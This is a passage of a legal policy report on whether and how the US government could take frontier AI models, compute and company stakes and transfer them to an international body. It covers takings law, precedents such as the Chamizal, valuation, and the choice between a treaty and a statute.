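# Legal authority to transfer government-held AI models, computing hardware and control to an international body

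## What would be transferred, and to what kind of body

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable AI models currently available. Some proposals for governing AI would move that work to an international organization, with several governments sharing the costs and decisions. A government that already controlled a developer would then have to hand over the models, the hardware they run on, or the right to decide what to build next. Whether it could do so lawfully depends mostly on domestic law. In the United States, the relevant sources are the Constitution, statutes about federal property and secret information, and earlier transfers, including that of the Panama Canal. No government has yet transferred AI assets in this way, so all the precedents involve other kinds of property.

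### What there is to hand over

A trained AI model consists of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. A copy is therefore the easiest thing to transfer, and the giver keeps the original. It is also the hardest thing to recover, because if the two parties later disagree, the recipient can promise to delete its copy but has no good way to prove that it hasn't kept another.

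Exclusive title to the weights is the legal right to be the only party who may use, copy or license the model. A government can transfer title by signing a document, and the recipient can return it the same way, though the returned title is worth less if uncontrolled copies are still running. Title to weights is less secure than title to a building. Trade secret law protects weights only while they stay secret, and it is doubtful whether copyright covers numbers produced by a training process with no human author.

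Compute, meaning the chips and data centers used to train and run models, is like ordinary property in that the recipient can give it back and inspectors can count it. But chips age quickly, and a data center stays where it was built, so the host country keeps some practical control over it no matter who owns it.

Company shares can be returned by changing a register, although the company may have lost its best people by then. Patents can also be returned, but with less of their term left. Trade secrets such as training methods can't really be returned, because a foreign engineer who has learned one will still know it, and if it becomes public, no one has legal protection for it any more.

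A government cannot transfer researchers themselves. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labor, and American courts do not order people to keep working for an employer. At most, a government can transfer the employer's side of a contract. The researcher can usually quit, and is just as free to refuse to return to the government later. The last item is the power to direct research, which means deciding which models to train and when to release them. If the agreement allows it, a government can formally take back this power more easily than anything else it transfers. But decisions made in the meantime stand, so recovering the power to publish a model's weights achieves nothing if the organization has already published them.

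As a rough rule, the more an asset consists of information, the less a promise to return it is worth.

### How a government might hold it

Under an old rule of property law, nobody can give what they do not have, so the way a government gained its control limits what it can transfer.

A government can transfer the most when it owns the assets outright. If it has bought a developer, or taken it and paid compensation, it can pass on whatever the company owned, subject to the company's debts and contracts. It can transfer much less if it has only temporary possession. The US government ran the country's railroads during the First World War and returned them in 1920, but it had no right to sell the tracks while it was using them. With AI, even a short period in control of a data center may be long enough to copy the weights stored there, which the government could then physically give to an international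 body without any right to do so.

A minority stake gives a government even less control of the models, because the company owns them, not its shareholders. A government that owns 5% of a developer could give an international body 5% of the votes and dividends, but not the model weights. Even a majority shareholder cannot simply have the company give its model away, because the remaining shareholders could sue.

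A regulatory order gives the government no asset to transfer. An agency that can forbid a company to release a model still cannot give that model to anyone. The agency could agree to use its power as an international body asks, but whether the law allows it to take such directions is a separate question.

### Where matters stand

By this measure the US government has very little to transfer. It does own shares in some companies. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, counted 30 equity or similar deals under the Trump administration, including one for 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel. But it has only discussed taking stakes in AI developers. President Trump confirmed those discussions on June 5, 2026, and the idea was that "pieces could be given to the American public", according to Deutscher (2026) in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*.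 Under the plan, OpenAI would donate the equity. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake* later put the figure at 5%, worth more than $40 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. It described the talks as "conceptual" and noted that the plan might need an act of Congress. A person familiar with the matter told NOTUS, for *Trump Is Talking With Tech Executives*, that Anthropic was not discussing equity with the administration. No deal seems to have followed by early December 2026.

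Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would take far more, making the top AI companies pay a one-time 50% tax in stock into a public wealth fund. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that even a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion, and that owning a stake would give the government a financial reason to help the company grow. Presumably the government would also be less willing to transfer the company's best model abroad.

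Others want the government to take over the companies outright instead of acquiring shares. In October, the journalist Spencer Ackerman argued in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) that oligarchs should not control a weapon of mass destruction. When readers took this for a bailout, Ackerman's *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) put the right price at $20 and bus fare. The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation, so an American court would set a higher price. Adam Thierer argues in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution brings the same call for central management or public ownership, and that the country should refuse it this time too. Neither side is arguing about an international body, but a lawful transfer of a whole developer to one would have to start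 with something like the nationalization Ackerman wants, with just compensation.

On the receiving side, countries have signed an agreement on one new intergovernmental AI organization, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed it in Shanghai on July 16, 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more countries had signed by early August. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists all 37, which include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa but not the United States. The Chinese announcement does not say whether the agreement has entered into force.

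WAICO has a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council needs two thirds of all members present, must try for consensus, and may decide by a two-thirds vote only after exhausting every effort to reach it. The international lawyer Magliveras (2026) expects these rules to cause some trouble in the early stages. WAICO's priorities, as SESEC describes them, are training and joint research for developing countries, matching suppliers of AI with users, and supporting the United Nations' work, so a country could join such a body without handing over any chips.

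### The example charter

An organization that builds and owns frontier models would need much more from its members. Most proposals for one are vague, so it is hard to tell which laws they would conflict with. An exception is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by the research organization Forethought that ends with a plain-English draft treaty. The note defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks that humans can, and more cheaply. Forethought presents the plan as work in progress and expects it to be "almost certainly off-base in the specifics". The plan is still useful as an example charter because it is specific enough for a lawyer to check each provision against the Constitution.

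Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes a body modeled on Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global satellite communications network. Other countries would have "meaningful influence over only a relatively small number of decisions", and the United States would run things day to day. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that matter to the semiconductor supply chain (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Other countries, including China, could join later, as could very large companies, which would share in the profits but have no vote.

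| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founding members together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Later buyers, in stages | 23% | Countries only |

A country is in good standing if it has not attacked the members and has verifiably not tried to train very large models without permission. Countries in good standing would share half of the 10% equally and the other half in proportion to population.

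Votes follow equity. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions include which company gets the contract to develop AGI, when to deploy a model or release its weights, and whether to amend the treaty. Forethought gives two different rules for these. The summary of the proposal requires two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members (six out of nine). The draft treaty in the appendix requires only two thirds of the votes.

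The choice between the appendix's rule and the summary's could determine whether other countries can check American power. If only equity with voting rights counts, the United States would hold 52 of 67 voting points, or about 78%, before anyone has bought any of the 23%. If the 10% for countries in good standing also votes, it would hold 52 of 77, or 67.5%. Both shares exceed two thirds, so under the appendix's rule the United States could make every major decision alone, while under the summary's rule it would still need five other founders. If the percentages refer instead to all equity, sold or unsold, the United States would be 14.7 points short of two thirds, and the other eight founders together would have 15. The draft does not specify which reading is correct.

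The proposal includes two more safeguards that the draft treaty in its appendix omits, so a government that signed the treaty as it stands would not be obliged to provide either. Leaders of every founding member would have access to off switches for the project's data centers. If it proves technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founding member a part, so that nobody could decrypt the whole unless two thirds of the founders agreed. Forethought wants both safeguards in case the United States creates AGI and then seizes the data centers.

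Under the appendix, half of the organization's compute would be on US soil and half on the territory of one or more founding members. The organization would own the intellectual property in its work, including the models it produces. Members would contribute money or "in-kind services or products", so a model or data center that the US government already held would presumably count as an in-kind contribution. The draft does not specify who would own it afterwards, and it has no clause on withdrawal. The arrangement is interim, however, and members must agree on a permanent replacement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first.

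The last term limits what members may do outside the project. They could not train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP unless the organization approved and could check that the model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research in any meaningful way. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication of numbers with decimals, and the limit counts all the operations in a training run. An Nvidia H100, which the draft treaty gives as an example of a frontier chip, can perform at most about 10^15 of them per second in a common training format. At that speed, one chip would need more than 30,000 years to reach the limit, and a hundred thousand chips would need about four months.

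The organization could change the number as algorithms improve. Such a change is not on the list of major decisions, so it would apparently need only a simple majority of votes, which the United States holds. Every other member would therefore be accepting a rule that a foreign government could rewrite. American developers would be subject to a number that neither Congress nor a US agency had set, even if the American delegate had voted for it.

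### Who has to agree

International law would treat the charter as a treaty however the United States approved it. American law distinguishes three forms of agreement, all negotiated by the President. An Article II treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present before the President can ratify it, and the House of Representatives has no vote. A congressional-executive agreement rests on an ordinary statute, which both houses pass by simple majority before or after the negotiation. A sole executive agreement rests on the President's own constitutional powers and needs no vote in Congress. However, Congress controls federal money and, under the Property Clause of the Constitution, the disposal of federal property. The extent to which each form can be used for a charter like this one is disputed.

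The legal steps come in a rough order. The government first has to hold the assets lawfully. It then chooses a form of agreement and finds authority to give federal property away. If the agreement cannot take effect in domestic law on its own, Congress has to pass a statute. Officials must clear any secret or export-controlled information before the weights and hardware can be transferred. International officials can then take control and the organization's rules can start to bind, provided that the partner countries' constitutions also allow it. Lawsuits could interrupt at almost any point. Recovering the assets comes last, but the negotiators need to settle the terms for it before the first copy of the weights leaves, while the United States can still refuse to send it.

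## Taking a company's property in order to hand it on

If a developer's shareholders are willing to sell, the government can buy the company, provided Congress appropriates the money. If they refuse, the government needs eminent domain, the power to take private property without the owner's consent. The Fifth Amendment requires that the taking be for "public use" and that the owner receive "just compensation". Taking a developer's models to give them to an international body would probably count as public use, although no American court seems to have decided a case quite like it. Compensation could cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

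### The President needs a statute

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the secretary of commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills because a strike was about to stop production. Within two months the Supreme Court ruled against him, by six votes to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Neither a statute nor the president's constitutional powers, including those of commander in chief, authorized the seizure. Congress had considered giving presidents such a power in 1947 and decided against it. A president who seized an AI developer without a statute would be in much the same position as Truman, and a promise to give the developer's models to other countries would be unlikely to help.

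The statute also has to be clear about what it permits. In *Kohl et al. v. United States* (1876), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the federal government's first contested use of eminent domain, to get a site for a post office in Cincinnati. Congress had told the secretary of the treasury in one act to "purchase" a site, and the justices thought that word alone might not have permitted a forced sale. A later act settled the matter by adding "by condemnation", the legal term for taking property through eminent domain. A statute about AI models would need similar words, and should preferably say that the models are being taken for transfer to an international organization.

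### What counts as public use

Courts long ago stopped reading "public use" to mean only things like roads and post offices. In *Berman v. Parker* (1954), the Supreme Court let the District of Columbia clear a slum and sell or lease part of the land to private developers. The owner of a department store objected that the store was in good condition and that the government was taking from one businessman to benefit another. The justices unanimously disagreed, reasoning that once a goal is within Congress's authority, Congress can choose the means, including private enterprise.

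The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Hawaii Housing Authority v. Midkiff* (1984). So few people owned land in Hawaii that thousands of homeowners had to rent the ground under their houses. The state legislature passed a law that let the state force landlords to sell the land to their tenants, with compensation. The state never occupied the land, but the Court upheld the law because it required only that the taking be "rationally related to a conceivable public purpose". It left the legislature to judge whether the plan would work. A taking fails this test if its only purpose is to benefit a particular private party.

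The best-known case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005). New London, Connecticut, had lost a naval research center, and its unemployment rate was nearly double the state's. It planned to redevelop 90 acres next to a new Pfizer research facility, with a hotel, homes and offices. Susette Kelo and eight other owners refused to sell. Nobody claimed that their houses were in poor condition. The Court voted five to four to let the city take the properties, because the city was carrying out a carefully considered plan for the whole area.

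The majority left room for challenges. A city may not use a public purpose as a pretext for benefiting a private party, and a transfer from one private owner to another outside any wider plan would "raise a suspicion that a private purpose was afoot". Justice Kennedy, who cast one of the five majority votes, added that the Constitution forbids transfers that go to favored private parties and have only "incidental or pretextual public benefits".

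This could be a problem for the example charter, whose members would choose one company to develop AGI. Suppose Congress took OpenAI's models for the project, and the members then gave the contract to Google DeepMind. OpenAI would argue that the treaty was a roundabout way of giving its property to a competitor. The government could reply with *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Congress had let the Environmental Protection Agency use one pesticide maker's secret test data when it considered a competitor's application, provided the competitor paid. The Supreme Court acknowledged that competitors were the "most direct beneficiaries", but accepted that Congress wanted to make the market more competitive. OpenAI would have a much stronger case if it could show that officials had chosen Google first and drafted the plan afterwards.

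Justice O'Connor, writing for the four dissenters in *Kelo*, would have allowed such transfers to private parties only where the existing use was harming the public, as the slum and the Hawaiian land monopoly had. Congress could argue that an uncontrolled race to build AGI is harmful in this way, and that would be a better argument than New London had. Justice Thomas wanted a stricter rule, under which the government must own the property afterwards or the public must have a legal right to use it. It is unclear whether 52% of an international organization would be enough for Thomas. All five members of the majority have since left the Court, and in 2021 three justices voted to hear a case that might have led it to overrule *Kelo*. Many states have restricted takings for economic development, but those laws do not bind Congress.

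### When the recipient is foreign

Congress would presumably describe the taking as the American side of a bargain in which other countries accept limits on their own AI training and share the costs in return for a say over American models. Making bargains with other countries is an ordinary federal function, and the U.S. Supreme Court said in *United States v. Carmack* (1946) that the government must be able to take land for a public use "within its federal sovereign powers". Under *Midkiff*, a judge would ask only whether Congress could rationally have believed that the bargain would be good for the United States, which is a very easy test to pass.

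A company fighting the transfer would find its best support in *Kohl*, where the justices described eminent domain as a government's right to take property "for its own public uses, and not for those of another". They relied on *People ex rel. Trombley v. Humphrey* (1871), a Michigan case in which the state had tried to take land and turn it over to the federal government for a lighthouse. The Michigan judges compared this to the United States seizing land in a foreign country for that country's government, which could do so itself. *Pipelines, Electrical Lines, and Little Pink Houses* (2018), a law review article about energy projects, argues similarly that a taking must benefit residents of the state where it happens. The company could argue that a federal taking must likewise benefit Americans, and that a model shared among nine countries mostly benefits people in other countries.

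This argument is weaker than it sounds. The line in *Kohl* was not needed to decide the case, since the federal government was taking land for its own post office. The Michigan judges also assumed that the other government could take the land itself, and an international organization has no such power in the United States. New York, for example, lets the United Nations acquire land by gift or purchase "but not by condemnation", according to the New York State Senate's *Acquisition of land* (2014). And if the United States gets something valuable from a treaty, the taking that secures it is arguably for an American use, whoever holds the property afterwards. The company's argument is stronger when the United States gets less in return, and would be strongest against a gift of weights to a body in which the United States had no vote and the other members had promised nothing.

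New York judges have twice accepted that helping the United Nations is a public purpose. Hill (1947), in *Curran v. City of New York*, dismissed a taxpayer's lawsuit over land that the city had given the UN for its headquarters, relying on the UN Charter and on federal and state statutes. Waltemade (1972), in *In re the City of New York*, let the city condemn a private lot of 18,902 square feet opposite the headquarters, for a development including offices and a hotel where the UN would have priority. The second case comes close to a taking for an international body, but the UN never got the land. A public corporation would lease it and return it to the city within 99 years, and the UN's only influence over that corporation was that its secretary-general had to be consulted about some of the directors. Both rulings also come from state trial judges, so they don't bind federal courts.

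### The Chamizal

In the 1960s the federal government took private land to give it to another country. The Rio Grande had shifted in the nineteenth century, leaving a tract called the Chamizal on the El Paso side of the river. Arbitrators awarded much of it to Mexico in 1911, but the United States rejected the award. The two countries settled the dispute in 1963 by agreeing to move the river. Mexico would get about 630 acres and the United States about 193. The treaty, reproduced in the National Park Service's *The Chamizal Convention*, provided that each government would receive its land "free of any private titles or encumbrances of any kind". The federal government therefore had to take the land from its American owners before transferring it to Mexico.

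The *American-Mexican Chamizal Convention Act of 1964* authorized the U.S. secretary of state to acquire land "by donation, purchase, or condemnation", and listed "transfer to Mexico" among the purposes. An AI statute would need almost the same wording. Nearly 5,600 people had to move, most of them Mexican American, according to de Hinojosa (2023).

Congress authorized up to $44.9 million for the whole settlement, of which $4.2 million could go on payments to owners and tenants beyond the market value of the land. They could claim moving costs and related losses of up to 25% of the property's value, and business owners could claim up to thirty days of lost profits. The owner of a shop with no comparable property on the market could get the shop's "value in use", based on its replacement cost, less wear and obsolescence, and on the income it produced. A similar clause might be useful for AI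 models, which rarely have a market price either.

The National Park Service says owners received at least fair market value, but some of the people who moved remember it differently. Ana Parra, who ran a grocery store with her husband, said in 1994 that officials had promised to cover all their losses but "only sent a truck". Angie Nuñez told KBIA (2014) that the government had paid for her family's land but not the house, to which her father had just added four rooms. The act required claimants to document their expenses and losses, which may explain some of the difference between these accounts.

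Owners also went to court, but the reported appeals, both in the Fifth Circuit, are about price. In *Tony Lechuga and Wife Lydia Lechuga v. United States* (1968), the owners of a vacant lot contested only its value, and the court upheld the jury's award of $7,500. In *Wardy v. United States* (1968), the parties disputed what evidence the jury could hear before it awarded $500,000. Neither set of owners argued that giving land to Mexico was not a public use, so the court did not rule on that question.

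The Chamizal is therefore good evidence that Congress thought it could take property in order to hand it on, but weaker evidence that Congress was right. It was also an easier case than AI, because Mexico had an arbitration award in its favor and the United States was getting land and the end of a century-old border dispute. Still, Congress was comfortable enough with the method to provide for land acquisition again after a second boundary treaty with Mexico, in the U.S. Code's *American-Mexican Boundary Treaty* (2012).

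### Property of foreign governments

Some AI developers' investors include foreign sovereign wealth funds, which may have less protection than other shareholders. *Vesting of Iranian Assets* (1980), an opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel written during the hostage crisis, considered whether the United States could take ownership of Iranian government assets that President Carter had frozen. It found no Fifth Amendment problem, because the amendment protects "private property" and a foreign state's property is not private. It warned that taking the assets of private Iranian citizens would raise constitutional issues, so it matters who really owns a fund's shares.

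Even against Iran, President Carter could not take ownership of property without Congress. The emergency-powers statute he had used allowed him only to freeze it, and the older wartime statute would have required a declaration of war. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Congressional Power to Provide for the Vesting of Iranian Deposits* (1980) advised that Congress could authorize seizure without compensation, even of deposits in American banks' foreign branches, although foreign courts might refuse to recognize it. The United States and Iran settled in January 1981, before Congress had passed any such law.

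In April 2024 Congress passed the REPO for Ukrainians Act, which lets the President confiscate Russian state assets in the United States, estimated at $5 billion, and use them to help Ukraine. President Biden left office without confiscating anything under it. The act is a precedent for seizing property to benefit another country, but its supporters did not have to show a public use or pay Russia. The government could not avoid those requirements if it took property from an American company with private shareholders.

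### Weights and trade secrets

The Fifth Amendment protects personal property as well as land. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), raisin growers challenged a federal program that required them to set aside part of their crop for the government, 47% in one year. The Supreme Court held that taking raisins requires compensation just as taking a house does. This rule clearly covers data centers and the chips in them.

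Weights are a harder case, because the government could take a copy and leave the company with the original. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property under the Fifth Amendment, and that its value lies in excluding others. A company could therefore keep its weights and still lose most of their value. The developer might lose little if the international body locked its copy away for safety research, but the loss could be enormous if the body sold access to the model. The project would probably sell something, since members of the example charter would share in its profits.

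Congress might try to avoid paying by changing the rules in advance. Monsanto had a possible claim for data it submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law promised confidentiality, but none for data it submitted after Congress had warned that the agency might use them for competitors. The company had to submit the data to get a license to sell pesticides, and Congress might similarly make surrendering the weights a condition of selling a frontier model. The government tried this argument in *Horne*, but the justices replied that selling raisins is not a special benefit that the government can grant in exchange for property. Developers would say that AI is more like raisins, and the government would say it is more like pesticides. The government would have a decent case for the most dangerous models, but a court seems unlikely to let it demand every model on these terms.

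### What the government would owe

The government generally owes the owner the property's fair market value on the day of the taking, meaning what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *United States v. Miller* (1943) that the owner should end up as well off financially as if the property had not been taken. The government's own special need for the property does not count toward its value. If all of an international project's safety work depends on a model, the developer is owed what rival companies would have paid for it, but nothing extra for the project's dependence.

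OpenAI, for example, was valued at $852 billion in its March 2026 funding round. That figure applies the price of newly issued shares to all the company's shares, so it is only a rough guide to what the whole company would sell for. Buyers often pay extra for control, but nobody has tested whether all of OpenAI's shares could be sold at once at that price.

The cheapest option is the 5% stake that OpenAI has offered. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) cites a CNBC estimate that the stake is worth $42.6 billion. The government would owe nothing for a gift, and existing shareholders would bear the cost by owning a smaller percentage of the company. If Congress forced the transfer, it would have to pay unless it could persuade the courts that it was collecting a tax. Avoiding that payment is presumably one attraction of Senator Sanders's stock tax. The company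 would still own the models in either case.

Taking temporary possession of a company would often cost less than buying it. During the Second World War the Army took over a laundry, and the Supreme Court held in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) that the government owed rent plus compensation for any lasting damage to the business, including the loss of customers. Frontier AI developers have no rental market, so a court would have to come up with a figure. Suppose it set the rent for OpenAI at 10% of the company's value per year. Two years would cost $170.4 billion. If the government also gave the weights to an international body, and this permanently halved the company's value, it would owe another $426 billion. The total would be $596.4 billion, about 70% of the price of buying OpenAI outright, and the government would still have to return the company.

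All these sums depend on the valuation date. An announcement could raise the price if investors expected a generous buyout, or lower it if customers and researchers started leaving. The following figures assume a rise of 15% or a fall of 25%.

| What the government takes | At $852 billion | After a 15% rise | After a 25% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole company | $852.0 billion | $979.8 billion | $639.0 billion |
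| 5% of the shares | $42.6 billion | $49.0 billion | $32.0 billion |
| Two years' possession at 10% a year | $170.4 billion | $196.0 billion | $127.8 billion |

The government would not normally have to pay for the rise. In *Miller*, it needed land in California to move a railroad out of the way of a new dam. Congress gave the project its final authorization in August 1937, and a settlement grew up in the area. When the government took the land in December 1938, the justices excluded from compensation any increase in the land's value since August 1937 that came from the project itself. By the same logic, OpenAI's shareholders could not claim the extra $127.8 billion in the first row if it came entirely from news of the buyout.

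The cutoff can come well before Congress acts. In *Wardy*, it was July 18, 1963, the day of the Chamizal announcement, about nine months before Congress authorized any condemnation. The owners started buying the tracts more than a year after that date, and the court would not let the jury hear what they had paid. For an AI project, the equivalent might be the day the member governments announced a deal. President Trump's remarks in June 2026 about taking stakes in AI companies were probably too vague to set the cutoff.

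*Miller* was about a rise in value, but its principle that the owner should be no worse off suggests also ignoring a fall that the announcement caused. The government would then owe $852 billion for the whole company, not $639 billion. Proving the cause would be difficult because AI valuations can also move sharply when a competitor releases a better model, and both sides would hire economists to argue over what caused the fall.

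If the whole AI market crashed for unrelated reasons before the taking, shareholders would bear the loss. They also could not claim compensation for value based on government plans that had already fallen through. The owners in *Lechuga* wanted to be paid for the value a planned border crossing had added to their lot before the government canceled the project. The judges rejected this, writing that "Bubbles do burst". An AI developer presumably could not claim for a federal contract that had once raised its valuation but was no longer coming.

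Compensation may not include the value of a government permission either. In the Fifth Circuit's *Guerrero-Zapata Bridge Company v. United States* (1958), a dam built under a treaty with Mexico had flooded a toll bridge. The company got the value of its land and structures but nothing for its right to operate the bridge, because Congress had reserved the power to repeal that right. If Congress required licenses for frontier AI and reserved a similar power, it might later avoid paying for them. That would tempt a government to impose licensing before buying a company's property, though a license requirement designed just to lower the price would give the company another reason to sue.

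The company would not get paid for improvements the government made later. In a 2025 case about the border wall, the Fifth Circuit held that a Texas landowner should receive the value of her land but not of the barrier on it (Bloomberg Law, *Texas Landowner Fails in Eminent Domain Appeal Over Border Wall*, 2025). If federal researchers took a model and made it much better through further training, the developer could probably claim only the value of the original model.

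## Choosing between a treaty, a statute and a presidential agreement

A government that lawfully holds a frontier model still needs an agreement with the countries that will share it. For the example charter, the best choice is probably a congressional-executive agreement that Congress approves after the negotiations. An Article II treaty would be slightly safer from legal challenge, but it needs more votes in the Senate. A sole executive agreement would be enough for a few small parts of the project, such as exchanging safety test results, but the President could not use one to join the organization permanently or to give it federal property.

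| Route | Votes needed | What it can cover |
|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | 67 senators, if all 100 are present | Nearly any matter between countries, but it cannot appropriate money |
| Congressional-executive agreement | A majority of both houses, and usually 60 senators to end debate | Anything within the powers of Congress and the President, including spending, commerce and federal property |
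| Sole executive agreement | None | Only what the Constitution lets the President do alone |

### Votes, speed and durability

Thirty-four senators can block a treaty, while it usually takes 41 to block a statute. In 1993 the Senate passed the statute approving the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) by 61 votes to 38. As a treaty, NAFTA would have needed 66 of those 99 votes and would have failed. Under a procedure known as fast track, Congress had agreed in advance to limit debate on NAFTA and allow no amendments, so the statute needed only a simple majority rather than 60 votes. Congress could do the same for an AI charter. A statute must also pass the House, but the House would have to vote on the project's funding anyway.

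The treaty route can be very slow. President Clinton sent the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea to the Senate in 1994, and the United States still hasn't joined. *Treaties' End* (Hathaway, 2008) contrasts that convention with a free trade agreement with Peru, which the two governments signed in 2006 and both houses of Congress approved by December 2007. A president acting alone can sign an agreement and bring it into force on the same day.

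The next president can drop a sole executive agreement just as quickly. Countries that had stopped training their own frontier models in return for a share in the American one would want something more durable. But presidents also claim the power to withdraw from treaties, and in 1979 the Supreme Court declined to stop President Carter from ending the defense treaty with Taiwan. *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* proposes a "mirror principle", under which leaving an agreement would normally require as much participation by Congress as joining it did. The courts have not adopted it. Hathaway makes the more practical suggestion that Congress can write limits on withdrawal into the statute that approves the agreement.

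### Whether a statute can replace a treaty

The treaty is the only method the Constitution sets out for the federal government to make international agreements. As early as 1792, however, Congress used another method when it authorized the postmaster general to make arrangements with foreign postmasters. The United States made 60 treaties and 27 executive agreements in its first fifty years under the Constitution, and 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements between 1939 and 1989. These counts come from a draft in The ALI Adviser's *Executive Agreements and Nonbinding Instruments* by the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers and judges whose legal summaries courts often cite. Most executive agreements rest at least partly on a statute.

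The law professors Bruce Ackerman and David Golove defended this practice in 1995, after Congress had approved NAFTA, arguing that the constitutional rule had changed in the 1930s and 1940s. In 1945 the House debated a constitutional amendment that would have let a majority of both houses approve treaties. According to Hathaway, it failed partly because many members thought they could get the same result without it. That summer Congress passed an ordinary statute approving the Bretton Woods agreements, which created the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. In Ackerman and Golove's view, the President, Congress and the courts had by then established that a president could use either a treaty or a statute.

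Laurence Tribe, another law professor, replied that the text and structure of the Constitution make the treaty the only route for significant agreements. Tribe denied that Congress could invent an alternative just because the Treaty Clause does not contain the word "only". Tribe added that if the two methods were fully interchangeable, Congress could even make international agreements without the President. In Tribe's view, presidents should have sent NAFTA, the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements and Bretton Woods to the Senate as treaties.

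This reading of the text is defensible, but a judge who accepted it would have to explain how the United States could still belong to the IMF, which it joined under a statute rather than a treaty. The executive branch rejected the reading in 1994, when the Justice Department advised in *Whether Uruguay Round Agreements Required Ratification as a Treaty* that Congress could approve the WTO agreements by statute.

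John Yoo took a position between the two in *Laws as Treaties* (2001), arguing that agreements on matters Congress can regulate, such as trade, must go through both houses, and that others must be treaties. Mulligan (2023), in *International Law and Agreements*, lists human rights, military alliances and arms control among the subjects Yoo would leave to treaties. The example charter would be hard to classify under Yoo's approach because it covers several kinds of subject. Sharing profits and limiting what companies may train are matters of commerce. But the training limit also applies to member countries, so it presumably covers their armed forces, which makes it look like arms control. The draft also offers countries in good standing a commitment that AI will not be used to persecute people on their soil, which resembles a human rights provision. Yoo would presumably want a statute for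 some of the charter and a treaty for the rest. A federal appeals court has called this approach "unhelpful" because judges would have to decide which agreements belong in which category.

Hathaway examined the agreements the United States made in the 1980s and 1990s and found that practice fitted none of these theories. Presidents used treaties for extradition and human rights and statutes for most free trade agreements, mainly for historical and political reasons. Hathaway would replace nearly all treaties with congressional-executive agreements, provided that Congress votes on the negotiated text rather than authorizing an agreement in advance. This condition seems wise for AI, since a Congress that voted in advance could not know, for example, whether other members of the international body could outvote the United States on releasing a model's weights.

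The American Law Institute has become more cautious about whether a statute can replace a treaty. In its 1987 Restatement, it wrote that the prevailing view allowed this "in every instance". The new draft calls the question of which agreements must go to the Senate "unclear and contested". Members approved the draft at their 2026 annual meeting, subject to amendments, according to the Institute's *The Foreign Relations Law of the United States (Phase II)*. Hathaway is one of the draft's three drafters.

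A court would probably not stop the United States from joining the example charter by statute. When opponents of NAFTA sued because it was not a treaty, the Eleventh Circuit ruled in 2001 that whether it had to be one was a political question, which judges should not decide. But no court has held that treaties and agreements approved by statute are fully interchangeable, as Mulligan notes.

Senators are more likely than judges to object to the choice of legal instrument. When consenting to several arms control treaties, the Senate has declared that it will consider agreements limiting American forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" only as treaties. A 1961 statute is less strict, allowing such limits by treaty or by further legislation. Nobody has decided whether an AI model is an armament, but the question would surely arise if a limit stopped the Pentagon from training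 its own large models.

If it did, supporters of the charter could cite the 1972 interim agreement with the Soviet Union on nuclear missiles. Congress approved it by statute as a five-year stopgap while the two countries negotiated a permanent treaty. The example charter is also interim, although it could last much longer than five years.

### How the United States joined other organizations

The United States has joined international bodies by both treaty and statute. In July 1945 the Senate consented to the UN Charter as a treaty by 89 votes to 2 and passed the Bretton Woods statute by 61 to 16. Both votes exceeded the two thirds needed for a treaty, so President Truman could have used either route for both. The United States joined the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) by treaty in 1957 and the WTO by statute in 1994. Statutes also authorize the attorney general to "accept and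 maintain" membership in Interpol, the police organization, and the President to accept membership in a conference on private international law.

An AI organization would resemble the IAEA in handling something dangerous and the IMF in needing a lot of money from its members, so precedent supports either a treaty or a statute. The State Department's checklist doesn't settle the choice either. Its eight factors include the risks to the nation as a whole, past practice with similar agreements, and the preference of Congress. Hathaway thinks only two of the eight really help in choosing between a treaty and a statute.

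### Intelsat

The best precedent for the example charter is its own model, Intelsat. The draft treaty even calls the new body "Intelsat for AGI".

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the US government decided who should own a global satellite system, which President Kennedy announced plans for in 1961. The Defense Department favored a private owner because it feared that legislation would take too long. The State Department wanted public ownership so that it could negotiate with other governments. The Communications Satellite Act of August 1962 created a private company, Comsat, to build the system with other nations. Telephone and telegraph companies were to hold half the shares and the public the other half. The President appointed three of the fifteen directors.

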